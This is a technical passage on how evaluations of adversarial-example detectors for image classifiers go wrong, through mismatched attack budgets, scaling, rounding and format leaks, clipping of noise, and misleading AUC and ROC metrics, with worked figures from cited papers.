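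Too small a budget can weaken the attack considerably. Inkawhich reports that FGSM reduced an MNIST classifier's accuracy from 99.12% to 87.43% at ε = 0.1 and to 14.11% at ε = 0.3. The inputs have a standard deviation of 0.3081 before normalisation, so code that added 0.3 directly to the normalised values would apply a budget of only 0.092 on the original scale. The classifier would still label almost 90% of the images correctly, and the evaluation would report this as its accuracy at ε = 0.3.

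The effect on the detector's AUC depends on whether the evaluation keeps failed attacks. Keeping them tends to lower the AUC, because the adversarial group then consists mostly of images that are barely changed and still correctly classified. If the evaluation discards them, only the images that are easiest to attack remain, and the selection effect described earlier can raise the AUC.

Too large a budget usually makes detection easier. A budget of 40/255 lets the attack change each value by 16% of the full range. *MEAD* (2022) tested detection of PGD at several budgets in the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels. It reported AUCs of 0.59–0.63 at ε = 5, 0.72–0.77 at ε = 10 and 0.88–0.93 at ε = 20. A fourfold error in the budget could therefore make a nearly useless detector look good, or the reverse.

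The trend did not continue at ε = 40, where the AUCs were between 0.72 and 0.91 and none was higher than at ε = 20. An oversized attack therefore does not necessarily make a detector look better, but the stated budget is still wrong, and any comparison with other detectors at that budget is invalid.

### When every image is wrongly scaled

If the code applies the same wrong scaling to all images, the clean and adversarial images remain comparable. But the evaluation tests the detector on a network that nobody would deploy, so the AUC may not hold for the network in normal use.

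The main symptom of wrong input scaling is a drop in clean accuracy. If the code divides by 255 twice, all pixel values lie between 0 and 1/255, so every image is almost black. A ten-class classifier would probably give nearly all of them the same label and have an accuracy of about 10%. An attack with a budget of 8/255 could change a pixel by eight times the remaining difference between black and white, and almost any detector would flag such a change.

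Smaller scaling errors can leave clean performance nearly intact and still distort the results under attack. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, documented such a case. Optical-flow networks estimate how far each point moves between two video frames. Ranjan and colleagues had attacked several of them in 2019 by pasting a patch into both frames. Schrodi and colleagues found that this evaluation had scaled the inputs of two networks to [−1,1], whereas in training the networks had received values in [0,1] minus the channel means. They repeated the tests with both scalings. The table gives the average error of the estimated motion, with the larger of two patches in its most damaging position:

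| Network | Input scaling | Error without attack | Error with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | [−1,1] | 14.52 | 197.00 |
| FlowNetC | As in training | 11.50 | 51.99 |
| FlowNet2 | [−1,1] | 11.82 | 43.14 |
| FlowNet2 | As in training | 10.07 | 13.36 |

Correcting the scaling reduced FlowNet2's error by 15% without the attack and by 69% with it. The error the patch added fell from 31.3 to 3.3, so most of the network's apparent vulnerability came from the wrong scaling. FlowNetC remained vulnerable, and Schrodi and colleagues accept the original finding for that network.

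On an easy dataset, clean accuracy may not reveal a missing preprocessing step. The current version of Inkawhich's tutorial normalises its MNIST images, using loading code copied from the example that trained the network. An earlier version, which names the same training example, omitted this step and still reported a clean accuracy of 98.10%, high enough that few readers would suspect a fault. The current version reports 99.12%, but the two versions use different network architectures, so the missing step may not account for the whole difference.

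Comparing clean accuracy with the network's known accuracy is therefore more informative than checking that it looks high. Alibi Detect's example does this before scoring the detector, and accuracy on clean images matches the expected 93.15%. It then checks that accuracy is close to zero on the two sets of adversarial images, where it is 0.00% and 0.02%.

Batch normalisation in training mode can hide an input-scaling error. If the first convolution feeds directly into a batch-normalisation layer, doubling every input also doubles the standard deviation by which the layer divides, so the layer's output hardly changes. Clean accuracy may then look normal until someone switches the model to evaluation mode.

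### Scaling errors in one group

An attack function may expect images in [0,1] while the data loader supplies normalised ones. Code that converts between the two can easily normalise the adversarial images twice and the clean images once. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, one normalisation maps [0,1] to [−2.5, 2.5], and a second maps that to [−15, 10]. An 8-bit colour value of 200 becomes 1.42 in the clean group and 4.61 in the adversarial group.

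Almost any detector score would separate these groups. The network would also mislabel many of the doubly normalised images regardless of the attack, so the reported attack success rate and AUC would both be high even with a budget of zero. Inkawhich tests ε = 0, which would expose this error because the images still go through the conversion to [0,1] and back, and the accuracy afterwards should equal the clean accuracy.

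A subtler difference comes from rounding. On the [0,1] scale, every value from an 8-bit file is a multiple of 1/255. Most attacks produce values between these steps, and the evaluation may keep the results in memory as floating-point numbers without ever saving them to a file. The following rule then separates the groups:

g(x) = max |255x − round(255x)|,

where the maximum is over all pixels. For a clean image g is zero, apart from tiny floating-point errors. If an attack moves one pixel to 206.73/255, g is at least 0.27. PGD with a random start leaves some pixels between steps in practically every image, so g would reach an AUC of 1. (FGSM with a budget of exactly 8/255 is an exception, because it moves each value by eight whole steps.)

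This rule would flag a clean image with invisible random noise and miss any adversarial image saved as an ordinary PNG file, so it does not detect attacks. A detector network trained on pixel values could learn a similar rule. The fractional values that Grosse and colleagues noticed in malware data are the same kind of cue.

Rounding the adversarial images to 8 bits before scoring prevents a detector from using fractional pixel values to identify them. Rounding moves each pixel by at most 0.5/255, which is a sixteenth of an 8/255 perturbation budget. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. They found that rounding slightly degraded the adversarial examples, but that a search over nearby whole-number pixel values could always restore their effectiveness.

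Other attacks are more sensitive to rounding. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, analysed 35 attack methods and judged that rounding could affect 29 of them. They also tested 20 open-source attack tools and found that rounding lowered the success rates of 14, eight of them by more than 50 percentage points. In an extreme case, the rate fell from 100% to 10%. Evaluators who round the images therefore need to recheck which ones still fool the classifier. Otherwise, the adversarial group may contain many images that are no longer adversarial.

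### Different file formats

JPEG compression discards some detail and leaves faint traces in 8 × 8 blocks of pixels, whereas PNG stores every value exactly. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) surveyed six datasets for detecting AI-generated images. In all six, the generated images were PNG files, while all or most of the natural images had been JPEG-compressed.

To find out whether detectors used this difference, Grommelt and colleagues took a detector trained on one of these datasets, GenImage, and tested it on uncompressed photographs of faces. It correctly classified 80.45% of them as natural, rising to 94.84% after light JPEG compression (quality 95) and 100% at quality 60. The photographs had no traces of a generator that compression could have destroyed, so the detector must have used compression itself as a sign that an image was natural. When they removed the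 differences in compression and image size from the training data, accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points.

Unlike a generated image, an adversarial example made from a JPEG photograph inherits the traces of the original compression, so saving it as a PNG file does not by itself create a leak. A leak appears if only one group is compressed again. For example, an evaluator might resize all images, then store the clean ones as JPEG to save space and the adversarial ones as PNG to protect the perturbation. Only the clean images would then have fresh compression traces at the network's resolution.

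How much this matters depends on the detector. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested training-free scores on real and generated images, including one that measures how much random noise changes a network's internal features. They re-encoded both groups as JPEG at quality 95 to remove the difference in format, which changed each score's overall AUC by no more than 0.01. The result may differ from Grommelt and colleagues' because a detector that was never trained on the biased data could not have learned the shortcut.

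The format difference affected Zhou and Wang's robustness results. Before it was corrected, stronger compression appeared to improve one score, raising its AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. After the correction, the rise was half as large and came almost entirely from one generator.

### Different resizing

Resizing also leaves traces that depend on the method and the image's original size, so applying the same resizing code to both groups is not enough if they start at different sizes. Zhou and Wang compared two policies, each applied to all images: resizing the shorter side to 512 pixels, or cropping at the original resolution. For one detector, the AUC on images from the generator BigGAN was 0.911 with resizing and 0.528 with cropping. On Midjourney images, it was 0.834 with resizing and 0.989 with cropping. BigGAN's images are 128 pixels wide, so resizing enlarges them fourfold, much more than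 it enlarges typical photographs in the dataset.

The clearest case of a resizing fault in a benchmark comes from out-of-distribution detection. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, shrank LSUN and TinyImageNet images to 32 × 32 pixels and tested whether detectors could tell them from CIFAR-10 images. *CSI* (2020) found that the shrunken images contained artificial noise from faulty resizing. To measure the effect of this noise, *CSI* scored images without a neural network, by comparing each image's sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels with the average for the CIFAR-10 training images.

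| Test images | AUC with the original resizing | AUC with corrected resizing |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 0.957 | 0.441 |
| ImageNet | 0.905 | 0.528 |

For comparison, pytorch-ood's example reports AUCs for ODIN of 0.947 on the resized LSUN and 0.914 on the resized TinyImageNet images. A simple measure of roughness does about as well on this benchmark as ODIN, which uses a trained network, so a high AUC there is weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar content.

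The interpolation method alone may produce such an effect. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) resized the original LSUN images in several ways and found that existing detectors had unusually low false-positive rates with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies single pixels instead of averaging them. A similar difference could arise in an evaluation of adversarial examples if the code resized the clean images with one library when loading them, but read saved adversarial images that another library had already resized.

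## Clipping of noisy inputs

Adding random noise to an image can push pixel values below black or above white. Clipping returns these values to the permitted range, which removes part of the noise. The loss is largest for pixels that start at or near black or white, so the same code can add noise of different strength to two images. An evaluation can also clip to the wrong range, or clip the noisy copies in only one group.

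Noise-based detectors add noise to every input they score, and some evaluations include a control group of noisy but harmless images, like the one in the LID evaluation described earlier. No published detector is known to have had a clipping fault, and the figures below for the effects of clipping are derivations.

### How two noise-based detectors work

Small random noise barely changes a network's output for an ordinary image. It usually changes the output more for an image that an attack has pushed only just into the wrong class, and the two detectors below use this difference.

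Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measure the direction in which noise moves the logits. Suppose the classifier gives an image x the label y. For every other class z, the detector takes the difference between the two logits, f_z(x) − f_y(x), which is negative as long as y is ahead. It then adds noise η and computes how much the difference changes:

g = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)].

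The detector averages g over many draws of noise. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so it also subtracts the mean of g for clean training images of class y and divides by the standard deviation. It flags the image if the result reaches the threshold for any class z.

For example, an attack might make a classifier label a picture of a cat as "dog", with logits of 9.0 for dog and 7.0 for cat (all numbers here are invented). If the average logits under noise are 8.3 and 7.9, the cat logit minus the dog logit rises from −2.0 to −0.4, so g averages 1.6. If g has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4 for clean images of dogs, the standardised value is 3.0. The noise has partly undone the attack, although the label is still "dog". Roth and colleagues found that noise generally does not restore the original label, so they measure the shift instead.

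The detector uses uniform, Bernoulli and Gaussian noise at several strengths, with 256 draws for each, and takes a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.1% of PGD examples with a budget of 8/255 and flagged 0.2% of clean images.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu et al., 2019; also cited as Hu et al.) combines a noise check with a count of attack steps. The noise check adds Gaussian noise once and sums the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which gives a number between 0 and 2. Yu and colleagues chose the noise level so that predictions on real images would hardly change. This allowed a standard deviation σ of 0.1 on ImageNet but only 0.01 on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was much less robust to noise.

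An attacker who knows about the noise check can pass it by pushing the image deep into the region of the wrong class, where noise has little effect. Tramèr and colleagues note that other researchers had already broken a defence related to the noise check on its own. To catch such images, the detector also runs PGD on the input and counts the steps needed to change its label. Natural images lie close to a decision boundary, so they need only a few steps, but an image deep inside a class needs many.

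The detector makes two such counts, one towards a chosen class and one towards any other class. It flags the input if the noise response or either count exceeds its threshold. It caught 97.6% of adversarial ImageNet images at an FPR of 5% when the attacker used PGD with a budget of 0.03 and knew nothing about the detector.

### Noisy images as a control group

A detector that flags any altered image would be of little use, because ordinary images also contain noise. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) therefore tested whether their detector, which combines kernel density with dropout variance, could tell adversarial images from both clean and noisy ones. They reported AUCs of 85–93% when the negative class included both clean and noisy images.

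If the non-adversarial images are half clean and half noisy, the combined AUC is the average of the AUC for adversarial against clean images and the AUC for adversarial against noisy images. If these are 0.95 and 0.80, the combined AUC is 0.875. Any error that makes noisy images easier to distinguish from adversarial ones therefore raises the reported AUC.

The comparison is fair only if the noise is about as large as the attack. In *detecting adversarial samples*, the released code, Feinman and colleagues preset a σ for each attack so that the average L2 size of the noise equals that of the attack:

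| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.310 | 0.050 |
| Iterated FGSM, stopped when the label changes | 0.128 | 0.009 |
| Iterated FGSM, all 50 steps | 0.265 | 0.039 |

A σ equal to the budget would be about right for FGSM, but more than five times too large on CIFAR-10 for the attack that stops early. The code includes a warning that users should update the presets if they change the attack.

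For an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, the code turns an equal number of randomly chosen pixels white. It draws these pixels with replacement, so it can pick the same one twice. If the attack changed 78 pixels of a digit, the control image would average about 74 changed pixels. Evaluators should therefore measure the size of the control noise instead of relying on the intended value.

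### How much noise clipping removes

Take Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a pixel that lies a distance of aσ above black. Clipping stops the noise from lowering the pixel by more than aσ. The noise energy, meaning the average squared change, falls from σ² to σ² times

Φ(a) − a·φ(a) + a²·Φ(−a),

where Φ is as before and φ is the standard normal density. Clipping removes only downward changes, so the average change is no longer zero. It is now σ times

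φ(a) − a·Φ(−a).

| Distance from the edge | Energy kept | Average change, away from the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40σ |
| 0.5σ | 59% | 0.20σ |
| 1σ | 76% | 0.08σ |
| 2σ | 96% | 0.01σ |
| 3σ | 99.8% | less than 0.001σ |

For σ = 0.1, clipped noise brightens a black background by 0.04 on average, about ten of the 255 steps in an image file. Near white, the average change is the same size but downwards.

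Some code clips the noise instead of the noisy image. For example, *Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019) describes a robustness test that limits Gaussian noise to between −2σ and 2σ before adding it. This keeps 92% of the noise energy at every pixel and leaves the noise average at zero, so the effect is the same for every image. The noisy image can still go outside the permitted range.

### Unequal noise in clean and adversarial images

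An attack changes how much noise remains after clipping because it changes how many pixel values lie at the edge of the range. The effect depends on the kind of image, as two simple models show. In the first, a handwritten digit has 80% of its pixels exactly at 0, and clipping does not affect the rest. In the second, a photograph has brightness values spread evenly between black and white. The attack raises or lowers every pixel value by the full budget with equal probability, then clips the result.

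The table gives the share of the detector's noise energy that remains after clipping, using noise levels and budgets from Yu and colleagues' experiments. (They did not test on digits.)

| Noise σ | Budget | Digit, clean | Digit, adversarial | Photograph, clean | Photograph, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 60% | 70% | 89% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 60% | 62% | 89% | 89% |

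In the digit, the attack raises half of the black pixels above the minimum value, so they can receive more noise. The adversarial copy therefore gets stronger noise than the clean one and its output changes more, which may be part of the reason a noise-based detector flags it. In the photograph, the attack pushes some dark pixels down to black and some bright ones up to white. The adversarial copy then gets slightly weaker noise, which makes it harder to detect.

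The difference is largest when the noise is small compared with the perturbation budget. A black pixel raised by 0.1 is ten standard deviations from the edge of the valid pixel range if σ is 0.01, but only one if σ is 0.1.

These figures describe the noise, but a detector's score depends on how the network responds to it. Noise in the empty border around a digit may have little effect on the output, so a 20-percentage-point difference in noise energy could produce a much smaller difference in scores.

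If the detector clips every noisy copy in the same way, the difference would also appear in real use, so it is not an evaluation error. But it is a weak basis for detection because it comes from the same removable cue as the border pixels that Carlini and Wagner found in MNIST. A high AUC on digits would also be little evidence of how the detector performs on photographs.

A noisy control group can help expose this cue. Adding clipped Gaussian noise to the control images also leaves about half of their black pixels at 0 and raises the other half, so a detector that relies on edge pixels would give these images high scores too.

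### Control groups that miss their target size

Clipping can also make the control noise smaller than intended. A digit from MNIST has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so unclipped Gaussian noise has an L2 norm of about 28σ. If 80% of the pixels are at 0 and keep half of their noise energy, while the rest lose nothing, the remaining share is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

The norm is the square root of the energy, so it falls to √0.6, or 77% of its nominal value.

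Suppose an attack has an average norm of 5. An evaluator who wants noise of the same norm might divide 5 by 28 and set σ to 0.18. Clipping reduces the norm of this noise to about 3.9. The adversarial and control images then differ in the size of the change as well as its direction, so a detector could separate them by size alone. To reach a norm of 5 after clipping, σ would have to be about 0.23.

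*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes scaling Gaussian noise to a chosen L2 norm, adding it to the image, and then clipping pixel values where necessary. Clipping would make the actual noise on dark images smaller than the stated norm. This would not help a detector, because the paper uses the procedure to count how many predictions on harmless images change.

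Feinman and colleagues' code clips both the noisy images and the attacks to [0,1], then prints the average L2 size of each, so anyone who runs it would see any mismatch. Its presets also fit the derivation. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, so if upward and downward changes are equally likely, clipping removes the change at a black pixel about half the time. The attack and the noise then both lose half their energy at the edge of the pixel range, and a σ close to the budget gives matching sizes even on MNIST.

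FGSM perturbations and Gaussian noise with equal L2 norms can still differ in how much they change individual pixels. On MNIST, FGSM changes no pixel by more than 0.3, while Gaussian noise with σ = 0.31 would change a few pixels of each digit by more than 0.6, even after clipping.

### Clipping to the wrong range

Clipping requires the lower and upper limits of the pixel range. In CleverHans, a library of attacks, the random-noise baseline takes these limits as settings. If they do not match the range of the input, clipping distorts the image as well as the noise.

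The most harmful version clips normalised inputs to [0,1]. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, normalised values of 0 and 1 correspond to pixel values of 0.5 and 0.7. Clipping therefore leaves pixel values from 0.5 to 0.7 unchanged, but turns everything darker mid-grey and everything brighter light grey. In a photograph with evenly spread brightness, this alters 80% of the pixels, even without noise. The correct limits in normalised units would be −2.5 and 2.5.

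A noise-based detector would then compare the network's output for the original image with its output for a version flattened by clipping. The score would mostly reflect the effect of clipping rather than of noise. With no noise added (σ = 0), a correct detector gives every image a noise response of zero, but this one would still give large values.

On MNIST, the damaged images may remain recognisable. MNIST images are usually normalised with a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, so clipping the normalised images to [0,1] limits pixel values to between 0.13 and 0.44 on the original scale. A white digit on black becomes a grey digit on darker grey, which a classifier might still label correctly. But most of the background noise disappears. With σ = 0.1 on the original scale, a black pixel changes only if the noise exceeds 0.1307, which happens about 10% of the time.

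Other mismatches are easier to miss. If images lie in [0,1] but the code clips to [0,255], it removes noise that pushes pixels below black but keeps noise that pushes them above white, so dark images lose more noise than bright ones.

Such an error can easily arise when code is reused. Ma changed the attack limits from [0,1] to [−0.5, 0.5] in the LID detector's code, which also reuses parts of Feinman and colleagues' detector. If a programmer made this change but left [0,1] in the function that creates noisy control images, the function would clip every pixel darker than mid-grey to mid-grey. The control images would then look nothing like the clean or adversarial ones, and a detector could easily recognise them.

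As with attacks, working in [0,1] and normalising last avoids these errors.

### Clipping in one group only

An evaluation might generate noisy copies in two places, for example if one script scores the clean images and another scores the attacked images. If only one script clips its noisy copies, the clean and attacked images receive different noise regardless of the attack.

If the code clips the noisy copies of clean digits but not those of adversarial ones, the noise in the digit model has a norm of about 21.7σ in the clean group and 28σ in the adversarial group. The norm varies by less than 0.8σ between draws, so the two groups barely overlap. A score that closely tracked the noise norm would have an AUC near 1 even with a perturbation budget of zero. If the code instead clips only the adversarial group, the adversarial images look more stable than they are, and a good detector can appear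 useless.

A similar error can affect the noisy images used as controls. If the code clips the adversarial images but not the noisy ones, about half of the black pixels in every noisy image have negative values, while clean and adversarial images have no negative pixels. A rule that flags every image without out-of-range pixels would separate adversarial from noisy images perfectly, but could not tell adversarial images from clean ones. With equal numbers of clean and noisy images, its combined AUC would be (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A trained detector could do better by combining this rule with a weak real signal.

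The attack code can also clip differently from the detector. To test an attacker who knows about the defence, Roth and colleagues averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies at each attack step, using the same noise source as the detector. If the attack code clipped these copies and the detector did not, the attack would be optimised against noise that the detector never uses. This might weaken the attack and so make the detector look more robust than it is.

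### Whether a detector should clip

The main reason to clip noisy copies is to keep them valid images. Image files contain no negative brightness values, and the network was not trained on such values unless its training added unclipped noise. Its response to them may therefore reflect their unfamiliarity more than how stable its prediction is under noise. A detector that sends noisy copies to a remote classifier may have to clip them, because the service may accept only ordinary image files.

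Unclipped noise has the advantage that it is the same for every image and averages zero. This matters for Roth and colleagues' statistic. For small noise, the average change in a logit difference is approximately

∇f · E[η] + terms of order σ²,

where ∇f is the gradient of the difference and E[η] is the average noise. Without clipping, the first term is zero. With clipping, E[η] is +0.4σ at black pixels and −0.4σ at white ones. The statistic then includes the network's response to a slight loss of contrast, which is a different property from stability under noise. When σ is small, this extra term could be larger than the effect that the test is meant to measure.

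Standardising the statistic removes the average extra term that clipping adds for each pair of classes, provided the clean training images go through the same clipping. It does not remove the variation between images. If the calibration uses unclipped noise and the test uses clipped noise, the average also remains, and the thresholds no longer give the intended FPR.

Roth and colleagues also rely on the image being the same whether the perturbation or the noise is added first. Clipping after each step breaks this equality. Suppose a black pixel, with value 0, receives a perturbation of +0.03 and noise of −0.05. If the perturbation is added first, the pixel goes to 0.03, then to −0.02, and is clipped to 0. If the noise is added first, the pixel goes to −0.05, is clipped to 0, and ends at 0.03 after the perturbation is added.

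Either choice can be reasonable if the evaluator states it and applies it to every noisy copy. The choice may make little difference for photographs with small noise. In the even-brightness model, clipping removes about 1% of the noise energy at σ = 0.01 and 11% at σ = 0.1. For digits, clipping removes 40% at any small σ.

Neither Roth and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues say whether they clip noisy inputs. Both define their scores on the image plus noise, with no clipping step, and mention the permitted pixel range only when describing attacks. Published formulas often leave out such details, so their released code may still clip. No known reproduction has run either detector with and without clipping, so the size of the effect on their reported results is unmeasured.

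## How ROC curves mislead

Readers of a paper usually see the effects of batching, scaling and clipping errors only through a ROC curve or its AUC. The curve depends on the order of the scores, so it looks the same whether the attack or a coding error ranked the adversarial images above the clean ones. Even a correctly computed AUC can make a detector look more useful than it is. The AUC also depends on which images the evaluator includes and which settings they choose.

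Unless a source is named, the figures below are derivations.

### Two causes, one curve

In the earlier model of pure batches, an attack shifted a channel's mean by 0.2 standard deviations. Averaging over 128 images raised the AUC from 0.556 to 0.945, because the same shift is 0.2 × √128, or 2.26, standard deviations of the averages.

Now take a sound detector that scores one image at a time and gives adversarial images scores that are on average 2.26 standard deviations higher. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, both detectors have the curve

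TPR = Φ(2.26 + Φ⁻¹(FPR)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With enough batches, the two curves coincide at every point. An operator who submits images one at a time would get an AUC of 0.945 from the sound detector and 0.556 from the other.

### Detection at usable thresholds

An AUC averages the TPR over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, but few operators would accept a detector that flags even 10% of clean images. The table shows what different AUCs imply at lower rates, again for normal scores with equal variance:

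| AUC | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.556 (batch example, single images) | 14% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 13% | 2.9% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.945 (batch example, pure batches of 128) | 84% | 47% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 58% |

A detector with an AUC of 0.95 therefore misses half of all attacks at an FPR of 1%. Reporting the TPR at 1% FPR shows this, but it does not protect against a leak. In the batch example, the leak raises the AUC by a factor of 1.7 and the TPR at 1% FPR by a factor of 28.

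In practice, clean and adversarial scores may have different variances, and the AUC alone then doesn't determine the TPR at a low FPR. For normally distributed scores with an AUC of 0.95, the TPR at 1% FPR is 75% if the adversarial scores have twice the standard deviation of the clean ones, but 17% if they have half.

Accuracy is even less informative, because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful or useless. On a test set that is half adversarial, it might catch 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or catch all of them while flagging 80% of clean images. They also tested two detectors trained to recognise adversarial examples, including one that uses the "outlier" class proposed by Grosse and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of clean images. Under the normal model, those rates imply an AUC of about 0.71, but a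 TPR of only 6% at 1% FPR.

Other security fields have moved away from the full AUC. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) notes that security papers often draw the FPR on a logarithmic axis, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends the same axis for attacks that guess whether an example was in a model's training data. One established attack had a TPR of 0% at an FPR of 0.1%, which is worse than random guessing. *LeakBoost* (2026) relies on the TPR at low FPR and the partial AUC (the area under only the low-FPR part of the curve), and treats the full AUC as supplementary.

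Readers need to know the range of a partial AUC to interpret it. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, measures the area up to an FPR of 20%. Without rescaling, this area is 0.02 for guessing and 0.2 for a perfect detector, so 0.18 is an excellent score, although as a full AUC it would be worse than guessing. Most of this range is still far above an FPR of 1%, but Rojas also reports some detection rates at fixed FPRs of 10% and 1%.

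Estimating a low false-positive rate (FPR) requires many clean images. With 1,000 images, the ten highest scores determine the threshold for 1% FPR, and a single score determines it for 0.1%. With 10,000 independent clean images, a threshold whose true FPR is 0.1% would flag about ten, give or take three.

### When attacks are rare

Test sets usually contain as many adversarial images as clean ones, but attacks may be much rarer in use. Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are adversarial, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean inputs, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.1%.

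*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), one of the first detector papers, uses the AUC because it requires no threshold, but warns that it is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other. The paper mentions precision-recall curves as an alternative. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, so it depends on the mix of inputs. The detector above has a precision of 99% on a balanced test set and 9% at one attack per 1,000 inputs. An evaluator who reports precision should therefore state the attack rate. Readers can calculate the precision at other rates from the TPR and FPR.

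The true attack rate is rarely known, and attackers can change it. An operator who automatically rejects flagged inputs may care less about precision than one who pays someone to check every alarm. The FPR matters to both because it determines how many clean inputs they reject or check.

*A baseline for unsupervised advanced persistent threat detection in system-level provenance* (2019), which ranks records of computer activity by how suspicious they look, gives two hypothetical examples of misleading AUCs. If all attacks rank between 900 and 1,000 out of 200,000 records, the AUC exceeds 0.995, but an analyst must check about 900 false alarms before reaching the first attack. If half the attacks rank in the top ten and the rest around 100,000, the AUC is only about 0.75, although the analyst finds half the attacks almost immediately. Under the normal model, an AUC of 0.75 would imply a TPR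 of 8.5% at 1% FPR.

### Which images count

Some evaluations count an attack that fails to change the classifier's label as a positive, some count it as a negative, and others exclude it. Rojas attacks 10,000 images at each budget and counts them all as positives, because the aim is to catch attacks even before they are strong enough to succeed. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) treats failed attacks as benign, so flagging one is a false positive. Many evaluations keep only the successful attacks.

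Suppose an attack succeeds on 600 of 1,000 images, and the detector flags 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Counting only the successes as positives gives a TPR of 90%, while counting every attacked image gives 62%. If the failures count as negatives instead, the TPR is 90% and the 80 flagged failures become false positives. An honest report gives the attack's success rate and the detection rates for successes and failures separately, so that readers can work out all three versions. Rojas shows the attack's success rate by plotting the classifier's accuracy next to the detection results at each budget.

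Evaluators often drop clean images that the classifier already mislabels, since an attacker has no need to change them. These images may be the ones the classifier is least sure about, so a detector based on uncertainty would tend to flag them. Suppose they make up 10% of the clean images, and the detector flags 20% of them but only 1% of the others. Its FPR is 1% if the evaluator drops them and 2.9% if they stay in. If the AUC is 0.95 against correctly labelled clean images and 0.60 against mislabelled ones, the combined AUC is

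0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915.

The FPR should cover all clean images, including those the classifier mislabels, because they will be among the inputs in real use. If they are left out, a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean inputs will flag almost three times as many, even if an operator might be glad to have the mislabelled ones flagged. An evaluator can also report a separate figure for correctly labelled images. Dropping mislabelled images is reasonable for other purposes. Rojas, for example, leaves them out only when calculating how often an attack defeats both the classifier and the detector, because a mislabelled image would count as a success without any attack.

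### Settings chosen separately for each attack

A deployed detector has one threshold, since its operator doesn't know which attack is coming. Suppose a weak attack raises the scores by one standard deviation and a strong one by three. Choosing the most accurate threshold for each attack gives a detection rate of 69% at 31% FPR for the weak attack and 93% at 7% FPR for the strong one. With a single threshold set for 1% FPR, the detector catches 9% of the weak attacks and 75% of the strong ones.

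A complete ROC curve avoids this problem because it covers every threshold. It does not help when the evaluator tunes some other parameter for each attack, such as how much noise a noise-based detector adds. Each parameter value gives a different detector with its own curve, so a table that lists the best value for each attack describes a detector that nobody can deploy.

Choosing the best result on the test images also inflates the reported AUC by chance. With 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, the AUC of a score that can't distinguish them has a standard error of about 0.04. The best of ten such scores, if unrelated, would have an average AUC of 0.56. Choosing settings on separate images removes this bias, and choosing them without the attacks used in the test shows whether they work on new attacks. Rojas selected network weights using FGSM examples and ran the main comparison with PGD.

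The evaluator also chooses whether high or low scores indicate an adversarial example. *A Comparison of Static, Dynamic, and Hybrid Analysis for Malware Detection* (2022) notes that reversing the criterion turns an AUC below 0.5 into one above 0.5. This is legitimate if the evaluator fixes the direction before testing and uses it for every attack. If a score has an AUC of 0.3 against one attack and 0.7 against another, reversing it only for the first gives 0.7 for both, whereas using the same direction for both attacks gives an average of 0.5.

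Reporting the better direction also makes a useless score look better than chance. With 100 images per group, the higher of the two AUCs for such a score averages 0.53. The average rises to 0.675 if the score only identifies an image's batch and there are four clean and four adversarial batches.

A detector can allow for attacks that either raise or lower scores by flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores, but it then has to divide its false positives between the two ends. For an attack that raises scores enough to give an AUC of 0.95, this split lowers the TPR at 1% FPR from 50% to 40%.

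### Images that are not independent

Sharing a batch makes scores resemble one another, and the earlier example showed how this can widen the true uncertainty of an AUC about tenfold. The effect is still large when the batch explains only part of a score. For a simple average, a standard approximation divides the number of images by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the batch size and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same batch. With m = 128 and ρ = 0.1, 1,024 images carry about as much information as 75 independent ones.

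The problem is worst at low false-positive rates. If a score consists only of the batch tag, 10,000 clean images in batches of 128 have only about 78 different scores. The 1% of clean images with the highest scores is 100 images, less than one batch, so a single clean batch determines the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

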